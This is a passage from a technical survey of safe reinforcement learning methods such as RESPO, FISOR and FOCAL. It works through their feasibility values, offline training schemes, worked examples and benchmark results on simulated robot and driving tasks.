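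| Steps until the violation | p(s) | Weight on reward | Weight on cost | Cost weight ÷ reward weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.95 | 2.1 |
| 69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 101 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | no weight on reward |

All five states are infeasible, so the undiscounted φ* would remove reward from every row. The learned version removes it only gradually as the violation approaches. V_c doesn't compensate for this, because it discounts a distant violation by the same factor γᵏ. A policy can therefore pursue reward for hundreds of steps while heading toward a violation that is already unavoidable.

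The cost weight falls toward 1 as p(s) rises. If λ were 100, cost would count 100 times as much in a clearly feasible state as in one that already violates the constraint. Because the same network is used for all states, infeasible states could then have little influence on it. RCRL has the opposite problem, since its multipliers are largest in infeasible states.

The recursion also estimates the probability of a violation under the current policy, not the safest one, because it includes no minimum over actions. Ganai and colleagues rely on p's slow learning to close this gap, so that p mostly reflects policies that λ has already made safe. Their proof says that p approaches the safest policy's value only as λ grows without limit. They also derive a finite value of λ that makes reducing cost take priority over reward:

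λ > R_max / ( (1 − γ) · γᵀ · H_Δ · P_min )

R_max is the largest reward per step, T is the horizon, H_Δ is the smallest difference between two cost values, and P_min is the smallest probability of reaching a state. If R_max = H_Δ = 1, γ = 0.99, T = 1,000 and P_min = 0.01, λ must exceed about 230 million. This bound is conservative, but far too large to guide practical training.

#### Other ways to handle random environments

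*RECREG* (2026) avoids the discount by fixing a horizon and learning a separate estimate for each number of steps remaining. The estimate for the full horizon is then an ordinary probability of a violation within that horizon. For each proposed action, the method checks whether this probability is below an allowed level. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead require the agent to reach its goal safely with at least a chosen probability, and they identify the states from which this is possible.

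A limit on expected cost can also enforce a limit on the probability of a violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. Over T+1 steps without discounting, the total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and so is the probability of having any. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for keeping that probability within δ. A policy that has 20 unsafe steps in 1% of episodes and none in the rest averages 0.2 unsafe steps per episode. It fails the condition for δ = 0.05, although its probability of a violation is only 0.01.

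These methods give the probability a clear meaning, but the user has to choose an acceptable risk, which RESPO tries to avoid.

### RESPO's experiments

Ganai and colleagues compared RESPO with seven other safe learning methods on six simulated tasks, with five training runs per method. Here, "violations" means the total cost per episode.

| Task | RESPO's return | RESPO's violations | Notable comparison |
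|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal (Safety Gym) | highest of the safe methods | some | the Lagrangian method earned less and ended at its cost limit |
| PointButton (Safety Gym) | second highest | among the lowest | RCRL earned slightly more, with over three times the violations |
| BallRun (PyBullet) | among the highest | almost none | RCRL had high return and high violations |
| DroneCircle (PyBullet) | second highest | almost none | the Lagrangian method earned more but ended near its cost limit |
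| HalfCheetah (MuJoCo) | highest of the safe methods | none | the barrier method had very low return and very high violations |
| Reacher (MuJoCo) | fairly good | second lowest | RCRL had high return and very high violations |

The tasks run in the physics simulators PyBullet and MuJoCo, and their constraints range from avoiding moving objects in PointButton to staying below a speed limit in BallRun. RESPO had the best overall balance of return and violations, but this is limited evidence for its treatment of random environments, because Ganai and colleagues explicitly added noise to only one task, DroneCircle (5% at each step). In some of the others, the randomness may come mainly from the policy.

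#### Recovery in the double integrator

Ganai and colleagues tested recovery directly on the double integrator, with the same limits of −5 and 5 that Yu and colleagues used. They started the system in infeasible states that still satisfied the constraint. RESPO brought the system back into the feasible set, but RCRL did not.

The test put RCRL at a disadvantage because it set h to 1 outside the limits and 0 inside. V_h is then 1 in every infeasible state whatever the policy does, so minimizing it doesn't favor braking. It would if h were the distance beyond the limit. From position 4 at speed 2, full braking stops the system at position 8, for a worst violation of 3. But once the system is there, staying and returning have the same V_h, so minimizing it would still not favor returning.

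#### Two drones and a tunnel

In another task, two drones had to fly through a tunnel one at a time. The first hard constraint was to avoid the walls, and the second was to stay more than 0.5 meters apart. A soft constraint, with its own cost limit, was to stay within 0.8 meters of each other so they could communicate.

In a task with two drones, RESPO learned a separate probability of violation for each hard constraint and used these probabilities to nest the objectives by priority. When the predicted probability of hitting a wall is near 1, the other terms lose almost all their weight. When it is low, the second hard constraint, keeping the drones apart, has the same kind of priority over the soft constraint and the reward. The drones reached their goals without touching the walls, but they briefly came too close together while one made way for the other, and they broke the soft constraint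 while one waited outside.

RCRL, *Feasible Actor-Critic* and the ordinary Lagrangian method all hit the walls. Their objectives added the constraint terms together, each with its own multiplier, without ranking them by priority. The result supports the nested design but provides little evidence on whether V_c is better than V_h.

#### Removing parts of the method

Ganai and colleagues also tested three changes to RESPO, the first of which was a faster or slower learning rate for p. Changing the rate tenfold cut the return by about half and left violations mostly unchanged, and changing it a hundredfold reduced the return to almost nothing.

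The second change put V_h back in place of V_c and kept p. On the four Safety Gym and PyBullet tasks, this version generally earned a fairly good return but had very high violations. This is the most direct evidence for V_c, but the comparison favors V_c. The version with V_h was handicapped by an h that is never negative. Ganai and colleagues also measured violations by their sum, which is close to what V_c minimizes, and did not report the worst violation. Zhang and colleagues' humanoid results have the reverse problem, because they reported the peak but not the sum.

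The third comparison was with a Lagrangian method whose cost limit was zero. This method had few violations, but its return was also close to zero. With a limit of zero, λ can only rise, so safety soon outweighs reward. The comparison isolates the effect of p fairly well, because RESPO's formula becomes this method's when p(s) is 0 everywhere.

RESPO's λ can't fall either, but its increases are proportional to V_c·(1 − p(s)). If a violation is certain within ten steps, 1 − p(s) is about 0.1, so λ grows about a tenth as fast as it would without p. Unavoidable violations therefore do much less to make the policy overcautious in other states. *Feasible Actor-Critic*, which Ganai and colleagues also ran with a limit of zero, has no such factor to slow the growth of its multiplier. In the Safety Gym tasks, its average multiplier grew to as much as nine times RESPO's, and its returns were very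 low.

Later results from Simsir and colleagues are less favorable to RESPO. Their method subtracts a multiple of a value like p(s) from the reward and adjusts the multiple according to the actual cost per episode. They set a cost limit of 25 for their method but ran RESPO with its usual aim of zero cost. On two tasks where a robot moves in a circle, their method had a higher return and a lower cost than every baseline, including RESPO, over six training runs. Aiming for zero cost did not produce the lowest cost on those tasks, although this comparison again comes from the developers of a competing method.

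Simsir and colleagues also replaced their probability-like value with a discounted cost estimate. On CarGoal this lowered the return and raised violations, and on one of the circle tasks it raised violations at a similar return. They expect the probability-like value to help most when the agent can see a violation coming and avoid it, and less when unsafe behavior lasts many steps, because the summed cost is then already a strong signal.

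## Training both goals from a fixed dataset

An online learner can correct wrong values by acting on them. If RCRL's safety critic rates a dangerous action as safe, the policy tries it, the car crashes and the crash enters the training data. An offline learner can't test its values this way. Suppose a dataset for the toy car never shows it accelerating at (6, 3). The networks still output values for accelerating there, and nothing in the data corrects them. A policy that searches for the best value will often pick such an action just because the error makes it look better than it is.

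Offline methods therefore add a third demand to reward and safety, which is to stay near the data. Zheng and colleagues write it as

D_KL(π ‖ π_β) ≤ ε

where π_β is the behavior policy, ε is a small number and D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is infinite if π takes an action that π_β never takes. This demand can conflict with both of the others. If the recorded drivers usually braked too late, staying near them is dangerous, and the best safe route may be one that they seldom took.

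Coupled methods like RCRL, which can already be unstable online, cope badly with the extra demand, because their critics have to keep evaluating a changing policy whose actions may lie outside the data. To test this, Zheng and colleagues adapted RCRL to fixed datasets by penalizing the distance between the policy's action and the recorded action a. The policy then minimizes

(π(s) − a)² − λ₁·Q_r(s, π(s)) + λ₂(s)·Q_h(s, π(s))

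This version exceeded the cost limit in 13 of 26 benchmark tasks. In the other 13 it stayed within the limit, but its reward was about as low as that of the worst recorded trajectory, or lower. Zheng and colleagues tuned it carefully, but it adapts a method designed for online training.

### How FISOR separates the parts

Zheng and colleagues' method, FISOR (feasibility-guided safe offline reinforcement learning), trains the safety values, the reward values and the policy separately. Neither set of values depends on the policy, so errors in the policy can't affect them.

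#### Safety values from recorded actions

V_h*(s) is the smallest Q_h*(s, a) over all actions, but an offline learner can only trust the recorded ones. It can't simply look them up and take the smallest, because in a continuous system the same state hardly ever occurs twice. FISOR uses expectile regression instead, a lopsided form of squared-error fitting. With u = Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s), the loss for V_h is

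L(u) = |τ − 1(u > 0)|·u²

At τ = 0.9, the value FISOR uses, an error counts with weight 0.9 if Q_h is below V_h and 0.1 if Q_h is above it. V_h therefore settles near the low end of the recorded Q_h values. (The original form of this regression, for rewards, favors the high end, so Zheng and colleagues call theirs reversed.)

The toy car at (3, 3) has Q_h* values of 0 for braking, 3 for coasting and 7 for accelerating. The table shows the value the fit converges to if these values are exact.

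| Actions in the data at (3, 3) | τ | Fitted V_h |
|---|---|---|
| all three equally often | 0.5 (plain average) | 3.33 |
| all three equally often | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| all three equally often | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| braking 10%, the others 45% each | 0.9 | 2.50 |

The true minimum is 0, and the fit approaches it from above, so this border state is classified as infeasible. The error grows when the safe action is rare. At (6, 3), further from the border, the fitted value is −2.09 when the actions are equally common and −0.50 when braking makes up only 10%, so the state still counts as feasible. This bias helps explain why FISOR's feasible set was too small in Wang and Zhang's Dubins car test, and why Zheng and colleagues found that lowering τ shrinks the set.

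An ordinary squared-error fit moves Q_h(s, a) toward the discounted safety target from earlier, with V_h replacing the minimum and γ = 0.99. The benchmark datasets record only a cost, not h, so Zheng and colleagues use the two-valued h (−1 or 25). They chose 25 because the method worked best when the predicted safety values averaged around zero, and they could check that average without running the policy.

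#### Reward values and action weights

FISOR learns reward values with implicit Q-learning, an established offline method. It trains V_r toward the high end of the Q_r values of recorded actions, and Q_r(s, a) toward r + γ·V_r(s'). Neither target depends on safety. The reward advantage of an action is A_r = Q_r − V_r, and its safety advantage is A_h = Q_h − V_h. A positive A_h means the action is more dangerous than the safest one.

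FISOR's policy imitates the recorded actions, but with a weight on each. The weights come from a short calculation. At a feasible state, the policy should have the highest possible average A_r, use only actions with Q_h ≤ 0 and stay within the divergence limit. Putting a price μ on divergence turns this into maximizing

Σ π(a)·A_r(a) − μ·Σ π(a)·log( π(a) / π_β(a) )

over the permitted actions. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities adding up to 1, gives log(π(a)/π_β(a)) = A_r(a)/μ plus a constant. The new policy is therefore the behavior policy multiplied by exp(α₁·A_r), where α₁ = 1/μ, and rescaled. An action that the behavior policy never takes gets zero probability, so the policy automatically stays within the data. At an infeasible state, the same calculation applies with −A_h in place of A_r and without the restriction on Q_h. The weights are:

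- exp(α₁·A_r) in a feasible state, if Q_h ≤ 0
- 0 in a feasible state, if Q_h > 0
- exp(−α₂·A_h) in an infeasible state

With α₁ = α₂ = 3, five recorded actions get these weights:

| State | A_r | Q_h | A_h | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feasible | 0.5 | 0.2 | – | 0 |
| feasible | 0.1 | −0.5 | – | exp(0.3) = 1.35 |
| feasible | −0.4 | −0.8 | – | exp(−1.2) = 0.30 |
| infeasible | – | – | 0 | exp(0) = 1 |
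| infeasible | – | – | 1 | exp(−3) = 0.05 |

The action with the highest reward advantage gets no weight because it leads out of the feasible set. If the three feasible-state actions appear equally often in the data, the new policy takes the one with weight 1.35 about 82% of the time and the one with weight 0.30 about 18%. In the infeasible state, it takes the safer action 95% of the time.

A higher α makes the policy more selective, while α = 0 makes it copy the permitted actions as they are. Zheng and colleagues set α₁ to 3 and α₂ to 5, which reduces the last weight in the table to 0.007. They also cap the weights, at 100 in feasible states and 150 in infeasible ones. The user thus chooses α₁ and α₂ instead of ε. (*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* replaces the weights with direct updates toward higher return or lower violation.)

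The policy is a diffusion model, best known from image generation. Training adds random noise to a recorded action, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy action and the state. To choose an action, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes it over several steps, five in FISOR. A diffusion model can represent two separate good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, whereas a single bell curve over actions might center on steering into the obstacle. FISOR multiplies each training error by the action's weight, and Zheng and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a large enough network, the model then generates actions from the weighted distribution. FISOR therefore doesn't need a second network to steer the noise removal.

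At run time, FISOR generates 16 candidate actions and executes the one with the lowest Q_h. This adds a preference for safety that the two-part objective does not have. In the example above, the policy picks the most cautious action 18% of the time, but FISOR executes that action 96% of the time, because it only has to appear once among the 16 candidates. The final selection can therefore undo much of the preference for reward that the weights give among safe actions. When Zheng and colleagues varied the number of candidates on one task, more candidates made the policy more conservative.

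### Where the reward advantage misleads

A lemma by Zheng and colleagues is supposed to justify the separate training. It says that a policy that maximizes the average A_r in feasible states also maximizes the return. The proof uses a standard identity:

return of π = best possible return + expected discounted sum of A_r along π's trajectories

The advantages here are relative to the best policy with no safety constraint, so they are never positive, and the best action in each state has an advantage of zero. Without a safety constraint, a policy can pick the best action in every state, which makes the sum of advantages zero and the return as high as possible.

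With a constraint, the action with zero advantage may be unsafe. The policy then has to accept a negative advantage at some states, and the sum depends on which of these states it visits. Choosing the safe action with the best advantage now can lead to a state where every safe action has a very negative advantage. The proof doesn't account for this because it assumes that the best choice at each state also gives the best sum.

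Suppose a robot comes to a fork. On the left branch, the next action earns a reward of 10 if it is unsafe and 1 if it is safe. On the right branch, the next action is safe and earns 5. With no discounting, the best unconstrained return is 10.

| Plan | A_r at the fork | A_r on the branch | Sum | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, then the safe action | 0 | −9 | −9 | 1 |
| right | −5 | 0 | −5 | 5 |

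Going left is permitted because a safe action follows, so Q_h ≤ 0 for both directions. With α₁ = 3, FISOR gives going left a weight of 1 and going right a weight of exp(−15), or about 0.0000003. The robot goes left, where the action worth 10 has zero weight, and earns 1 instead of 5. The identity ranks the two plans correctly, since −5 is more than −9, but FISOR uses only the column for the fork. The lemma is therefore false as a general statement about the constrained problem.

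The robot in this example loses reward but stays safe. The lemma's safety claim holds for deterministic systems with exact values, because an action with Q_h* ≤ 0 always leads to another feasible state. In practice, training can enforce this only at recorded states. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the data must cover the states the finished policy visits, which is hard to ensure.

The misleading advantage may still affect safety through the training weights. On the left branch, the safe action has a weight of exp(−27), about two in a trillion. In theory, rescaling the weights within each state gives this action a probability of 1, because it is the only one permitted. But the training loss omits that rescaling. The unsafe action has zero weight, so the network learns very little about this state, and its behavior there depends on what it learned from other states. Advantages this large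 may be rare, but the effect is strongest where unsafe behavior earns the most reward.

#### Keeping unsafe rewards out of the values

The lemma's reward claim becomes correct if the reward values are computed assuming that every later action is also safe. Going left is then worth 1 and going right 5, so their advantages are −4 and 0. Every feasible state has a permitted action with an advantage of zero, and choosing such actions everywhere maximizes the return.

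Some methods compute reward values in this way. *RECREG*, which learns online, restricts each reward update to actions that keep the probability of a violation within the allowed level. It includes a proof that repeated updates converge to the best reward values under that restriction. *Guardian* (2025) limits the update to safe next actions and rescales the policy's probabilities over them. For offline learning, *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) proposes a penalty that pushes the reward values of unsafe and unrecorded actions below those of safe actions. The highest remaining value on the left branch is then 1. Wang and Zhang also point to a 2026 method by Choudhury and colleagues that stops reward values from passing through unsafe transitions.

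In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) do something similar for limits on total cost. They add the remaining cost budget to the state and pair each recorded transition only with budgets that can cover its cost plus the lowest expected future cost. If the unsafe action on the left branch costs 1, it appears only in training examples with a budget of at least 1. The value estimate for a robot with a budget of 0.5 should therefore not include the reward of 10. They tested a version of the method on a grid world with known dynamics, where a standard solver can compute the exact optimum. This version matched the optimum when moves were deterministic and earned slightly less when moves were random. This is good evidence that restricted values can recover the constrained optimum, although their constraint applies to expected cost and not to every step.

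*EpiFlow* (2026) combines reward and safety in one value. For each state and each target return z, it takes the smaller of two margins, the return minus z and the distance from a violation. The best achievable return under the safety constraint is the largest z for which some policy keeps both margins at zero or above. At the fork, that return is 5. This result holds for deterministic systems and exact values, and *EpiFlow* adds a discount so that the updates converge.

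All these repairs depend on how accurately the learner separates safe from unsafe actions. If it mistakes the action worth 10 for a safe one, the value of going left will include that reward. It can also mistake a safe action for an unsafe one, and then the values leave out reward that the policy could have earned. FISOR's reward values don't depend on this separation, which makes training simpler, but they can favor the wrong branch even when the safety values are perfect.

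Zheng and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. It can happen only if unsafe behavior earns more reward than safe behavior and a choice precedes the unsafe behavior. The tasks in their benchmark where robots run may meet this condition, because they reward forward motion while excessive speed incurs a cost.

### Results on 26 tasks

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on DSRL, a collection of datasets and simulated tasks introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). DSRL scores a policy by its normalized return and its normalized cost:

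normalized return = (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

normalized cost = (C + ε) / (l + ε)

R and C are the policy's average total reward and total cost per test episode, and l is the cost limit. The lowest and highest returns in the dataset are r_min and r_max, so a normalized return of 0 matches the worst recorded trajectory and 1 matches the best. Scores can fall outside this range. A safe policy may be unable to reach 1 if the best recorded trajectory was unsafe. The small number ε prevents division by zero when l = 0 and is unrelated to the divergence limit. A policy counts as safe if its normalized cost is at most 1.

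The tests covered nine robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym and nine driving tasks from MetaDrive. The cost limit was 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the others. Each result averages three training runs with 20 test episodes each, and FISOR used the same settings throughout. The last two columns of the table show the published scores averaged over all 26 tasks.

| Method | Approach | Tasks within the limit | Mean return | Mean cost |
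|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | separate training, two-part objective | 26 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| CPQ | treats unrecorded actions as unsafe | 13 | 0.08 | 5.37 |
| CDT | sequence model that considers safety constraints | 8 | 0.45 | 2.64 |
| TREBI | diffusion model that generates safe trajectories | 5 | 0.32 | 2.32 |
| COptiDICE | corrects the distribution of the data | 2 | 0.49 | 7.96 |
| BCQ-Lag | Lagrangian method | 0 | 0.55 | 9.80 |
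| Behavior cloning | imitates all the data | 0 | 0.48 | 6.46 |

FISOR was the only method that stayed within the limit on every task. CPQ did so on half of the tasks, but its return on those was never above 0.08. The other methods, except behavior cloning, use expected-cost constraints, and most of them were very sensitive to the chosen limit.

FISOR also had the highest return among the safe methods on 20 tasks, though on seven of these it was the only safe method. Its return was below 0.1 on four tasks, including two where a car has to press buttons, which means that the robot mostly stayed safe but did little of the task. On the six tasks where another safe method had a higher return, the gap was sometimes large. In DroneRun, for example, CDT scored 0.58 at a cost of 0.30, while FISOR scored 0.30 at a cost of 0.55.

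FISOR aims for a hard constraint of zero violations, which is much stricter than a normalized cost below 1. In CarGoal1 its normalized cost was 0.83, or an average cost of 8.3 per episode with a limit of 10. The cost was 0.00 on seven of the 26 tasks. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that FISOR still fails to reach zero violations on some tasks, which they attribute to incomplete data coverage and imperfect values.

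FISOR did less well in Wang and Zhang's later comparison. With a limit of 10, it met the limit on 16 of 17 tasks and exceeded it on one driving task, with a normalized cost of 1.26. FISOR doesn't use the limit in training, so multiplying each normalized cost by its limit makes the two sets of results comparable. The average cost on that driving task was about 1.3 in Zheng and colleagues' results and 12.6 in Wang and Zhang's. Under the stricter limit of 5, FISOR would have failed four of the 17 tasks in the later comparison. However, Wang and Zhang may not have rerun every method, because four of CPQ's scores match Zheng and colleagues' to two decimals despite the different limit.

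### What the parts contribute

In one test of which parts of FISOR mattered, Zheng and colleagues replaced V_h with a cost value to separate feasible from infeasible states. The return fell on all eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, and the average dropped from 0.39 to −0.03. In CarRun, the return fell from 0.73 to −0.33 and the cost from 0.14 to 0.00. The overcaution that a cost value caused in their toy navigation task would explain this result, but not those in DroneRun, where the cost rose from 0.55 to 5.12, or CarCircle, where it rose from 0.11 to 2.16. Misplacing the border between feasible and infeasible states seems to harm safety as well as reward.

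Two other tests used the six Safety-Gymnasium car tasks. The first, mentioned earlier, removed the recovery goal by leaving infeasible states out of policy training. The second replaced the diffusion model with a Gaussian policy, which samples actions from a single bell curve. The table shows normalized costs.

| Task | FISOR | No recovery goal | No diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.26 | 4.61 | 0.72 |
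| CarButton2 | 0.58 | 6.53 | 1.73 |
| CarPush1 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.21 |
| CarPush2 | 0.89 | 3.10 | 4.45 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.83 | 4.00 | 2.71 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.33 | 5.46 | 2.82 |

Each change put five of the six tasks over the limit. The type of policy network therefore matters a lot, and FISOR's advantage over the methods in the main comparison can't come from the two-part objective alone.

The measured effect of the recovery goal is large but hard to interpret. The test shows that the policy needs to learn something in infeasible states. It doesn't show that minimizing V_h works better there than imitating the data or pursuing reward. A fairer comparison would keep those states in training and change only their weights.

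The two-valued h also limits what the recovery goal can do. Before a violation, the discounted safety value depends only on how many steps away the violation is, so the weights favor delaying it. With α₂ = 5, an action that postpones an imminent violation by one step gets about 3.6 times the weight. Once the robot violates the constraint, h is at its maximum of 25, so every action has Q_h = 25 and A_h = 0. All the weights are then 1, so the policy imitates the data and leaves a hazard only if the recorded robots usually did.

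Zheng and colleagues also trained FISOR and the strongest competing methods on half and on a tenth of the data. With a tenth, all the competing methods failed badly, while FISOR became slightly less safe but stayed within the limit. In another test, they removed the reward labels from three driving datasets and kept only trajectories with high returns, some of them unsafe. They gave every permitted action in feasible states a weight of 1 and left FISOR's recovery weights unchanged. FISOR drove more safely than plain imitation and than imitation with a safety penalty. Separate training makes this substitution easy, because the safety values don't change when the reward values are removed.

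### Data with few violations

FISOR needs recorded violations to find the border of the feasible set. If the dataset contains none, h is −1 in every recorded state, so the learned V_h is −1 everywhere and every state looks feasible. This can happen when data is collected carefully. For example, if a human operator takes over whenever the toy car reaches (2, 3) at full speed, and the recording stops there, the data contains an infeasible state but not the crash that would show it is infeasible.

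*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by generating the missing violations. Its method, PROCO, first trains several dynamics models on the recorded transitions and has a large language model write a cost function from a description of the safety rule. If up to 100 unsafe transitions are available, PROCO checks that the function recognizes all of them. It also checks that the function marks an acceptable share of the safe data as unsafe, and asks for a revision if either check fails. PROCO then runs the policy from recorded states inside the dynamics models, with some random noise in its actions, and keeps the trajectories that contain a violation. Finally, it learns V_h from the recorded and generated data. For generated transitions, it uses the worst prediction among the dynamics models.

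Xue and colleagues ask the language model for a cautious cost function that also marks states near a violation as unsafe. An infeasible state is then fewer simulated steps away from an unsafe one, so the models' errors have less time to build up. However, the function also counts some feasible states as violations. In robot tasks with only safe data, adding PROCO to several offline methods improved their safety performance by more than 400%. But the dynamics models learn from safe data and have to predict what happens just beyond it, where they have the least data. Xue and colleagues prove that PROCO detects every infeasible state if the true dynamics are always among the models' predictions and the discount factor is close enough to 1. They concede that the condition on the models rarely holds in practice, and their more realistic theorem gives a bound that weakens as the model error and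 the number of simulated steps grow.

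## Other ways to train and run a policy with two goals

FISOR trains its policy to imitate recorded actions, with exponential weights computed from its learned values. Another method can instead use the gradients of these values to guide the policy, or use the values to choose among several proposed actions at run time. The choice of method affects how errors in the values carry over to the policy, how fast the policy runs and whether it can learn online.

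### One gradient per transition

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, by Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, presents FOCAL (Feasibility-Optimized Conditional Actor Learning). FOCAL learns its values much as FISOR does, with the same two-valued h, but its policy is a conditional variational autoencoder. The encoder network compresses a recorded action into a short code, and the decoder network rebuilds the action from the state and the code. To choose an action, the program draws a random code and decodes it in a single pass through the decoder.

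If a is the recorded action and â the rebuilt one, the policy minimizes

‖a − â‖² − λ_r·Q_r(s, â) in a feasible state

‖a − â‖² + λ_h·Q_h(s, â) in an infeasible state

plus a term that keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve. The squared distance pulls the policy toward the recorded action, while the other term pulls it toward more reward or less violation. No transition mixes reward and safety, so the user doesn't have to weigh one against the other. The user does have to choose how strongly each value may pull against the data.

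Setting the derivative to zero shows where the loss for a feasible state is smallest:

â = a + (λ_r/2) · (slope of Q_r at â)

If the recorded action is 0.5, the slope of Q_r is 2 and λ_r is 0.2, the policy's target is 0.7. Suppose Q_h = 3·(a − 0.6). Then Q_h is −0.3 at the recorded action and +0.3 at the target, so the recorded action is safe but the target is unsafe. This can happen because the loss for feasible states contains no safety term. Keswani and colleagues prove that Q_h at the target is at most λ_r·L_r·L_h/2, where L_r and L_h are the steepest slopes of Q_r and Q_h. They leave out the safety term because it could push the policy deeper into the feasible set than necessary and reduce reward.

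#### The transitions that FOCAL drops

FOCAL checks both the state and the recorded action before using a transition.

| V_h(s) | Q_h(s, a) | What the policy learns from |
|---|---|---|
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | slope of Q_r |
| > 0 | > 0 | slope of Q_h |
| ≤ 0 | > 0 | nothing: unsafe action in a feasible state |
| > 0 | ≤ 0 | nothing: the two values contradict each other |

Dropping unsafe actions in feasible states, like giving them zero weight in FISOR, keeps the policy from imitating them. But it also discards the slope of Q_h at those actions, which shows how to make them safer. If most recorded actions in a state are unsafe, the policy gets few examples there, and its behavior depends mainly on what it learned in other states.

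The contradictory case should not occur, because V_h is supposed to be the smallest Q_h. Keswani and colleagues attribute it to errors in the networks. On AntVelocity, less than 5% of transitions fell into this case, and keeping them in training made little difference.

However, expectile regression produces this contradiction even when Q_h is exact, because the fitted V_h is above the minimum Q_h. For the toy car at (3, 3), with the three actions equally common, the fitted V_h is 0.91 although braking has a Q_h of 0. FOCAL would therefore drop braking, the only safe action, and train on coasting and accelerating, favoring lower Q_h. FISOR would also classify the state as infeasible, but would give braking a weight of about 95 and coasting 0.00003. Such states may be a small share of the data, but they lie on the border between feasible and infeasible states, where the choice of action matters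 most.

#### How value errors reach the policy

Keswani and colleagues' main argument for using slopes is that exponential weights magnify errors. Suppose the estimated advantage has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The weight exp(α·A) is then multiplied by exp(α·error), which averages exp(α²σ²/2) and has a standard deviation of

√( exp(α²σ²) · (exp(α²σ²) − 1) )

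For slopes, they derive an upper bound on the variance of the policy update that is proportional to σ², so the bound on the update's standard deviation is proportional to σ. The table uses α = 3, FISOR's setting for feasible states.

| σ | Average weight ÷ correct weight | Standard deviation ÷ correct weight | Bound for slopes, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.32 | 1 |
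| 0.5 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 90 | about 8,100 | 10 |

The calculation assumes uncapped weights. FISOR caps its weights, which rules out the worst cases but gives every action at the cap the same weight, as Keswani and colleagues point out. The theorem also compares how fast the errors grow, not how large they are. The bound for slopes contains a constant that depends on the policy network, and part of that constant has no general limit.

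A small error in a value can also have a steep slope. For example, an error of 0.01·sin(1000·a) never exceeds 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 10. The theorem smooths out such errors by averaging over random noise added to the decoder's output, but the actual training loss doesn't include this noise. The argument is a good reason to distrust large exponential weights, but it doesn't prove that slopes are more accurate.

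#### Results

FOCAL and FISOR stayed within the average cost limit on all 26 DSRL tasks in the comparison. Five other learning methods and plain imitation did not. The table shows the averages for each group of tasks.

| Tasks | FOCAL return | FOCAL cost | FISOR return | FISOR cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (9) | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
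| MetaDrive (9) | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

FOCAL had a higher return than FISOR on 16 tasks and a lower return on nine. Its advantage is clear on the robot tasks, but on the driving tasks it earned about the same return and incurred nearly three times the cost. Its safety was also less consistent than the averages suggest. On CarGoal2, the mean cost over three training runs was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit.

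To test the weighting argument, Keswani and colleagues replaced the slopes with capped exponential weights and kept everything else the same. On both tasks they tried, AntVelocity and DroneCircle, the cost fluctuated more and exceeded the limit at several points during training, while with slopes it stayed below the limit. This supports the argument for FOCAL's type of network. But FISOR also uses exponential weights and had a final cost of 0.00 on both tasks, so exponential weights alone don't make a policy unsafe.

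The difference in speed is clearer. In a 1,000-step run of a walking task, simulating and choosing actions took an average of 1.43 milliseconds per step with FOCAL and about 18 milliseconds with FISOR, which has to remove noise from its actions in several passes. A robot that needs a new action every 10 milliseconds could use FOCAL on that hardware but not FISOR.

Keswani and colleagues also trained FOCAL on only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest costs. Costs stayed at zero on all three tasks, but the return fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on AntVelocity and from 0.83 to 0.27 on Hopper. The return barely changed on HalfCheetah.

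### Choosing among candidates at run time

At each step, FOCAL generates 16 candidate actions. If any have Q_h ≤ 0, it executes the one of those with the highest Q_r. Otherwise, it executes the candidate with the lowest Q_h.

This rule is itself a two-part objective. It is the same rule that Li and colleagues apply at every state, except that it considers a few candidate actions instead of all possible ones. It treats the state as feasible if at least one candidate looks safe, so it doesn't need V_h. With all three actions as candidates, the toy car would still coast at (6, 3) and brake at (2, 3).

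A policy can therefore pursue both goals at run time through action selection, without having learned either. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for reward alone, using a cloned policy to propose actions and learned values only to rank them. Wang and Zhang's safety check on an imitating policy works similarly.

FISOR always picks the candidate with the lowest Q_h, so the toy car would brake at (6, 3) and earn less reward. FOCAL's rule follows the two-part objective more closely but has less protection against errors, because it picks the highest-reward candidate that passes the safety check, which may be an unsafe action that passed by mistake.

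#### What selection cannot repair

The rule can only choose from the candidates it gets. If all 16 candidate actions at (6, 3) accelerate the car, it drives through the wall even though (6, 3) is feasible. The table shows how often at least one candidate is safe.

| Share of the policy's proposals that are safe | 16 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |

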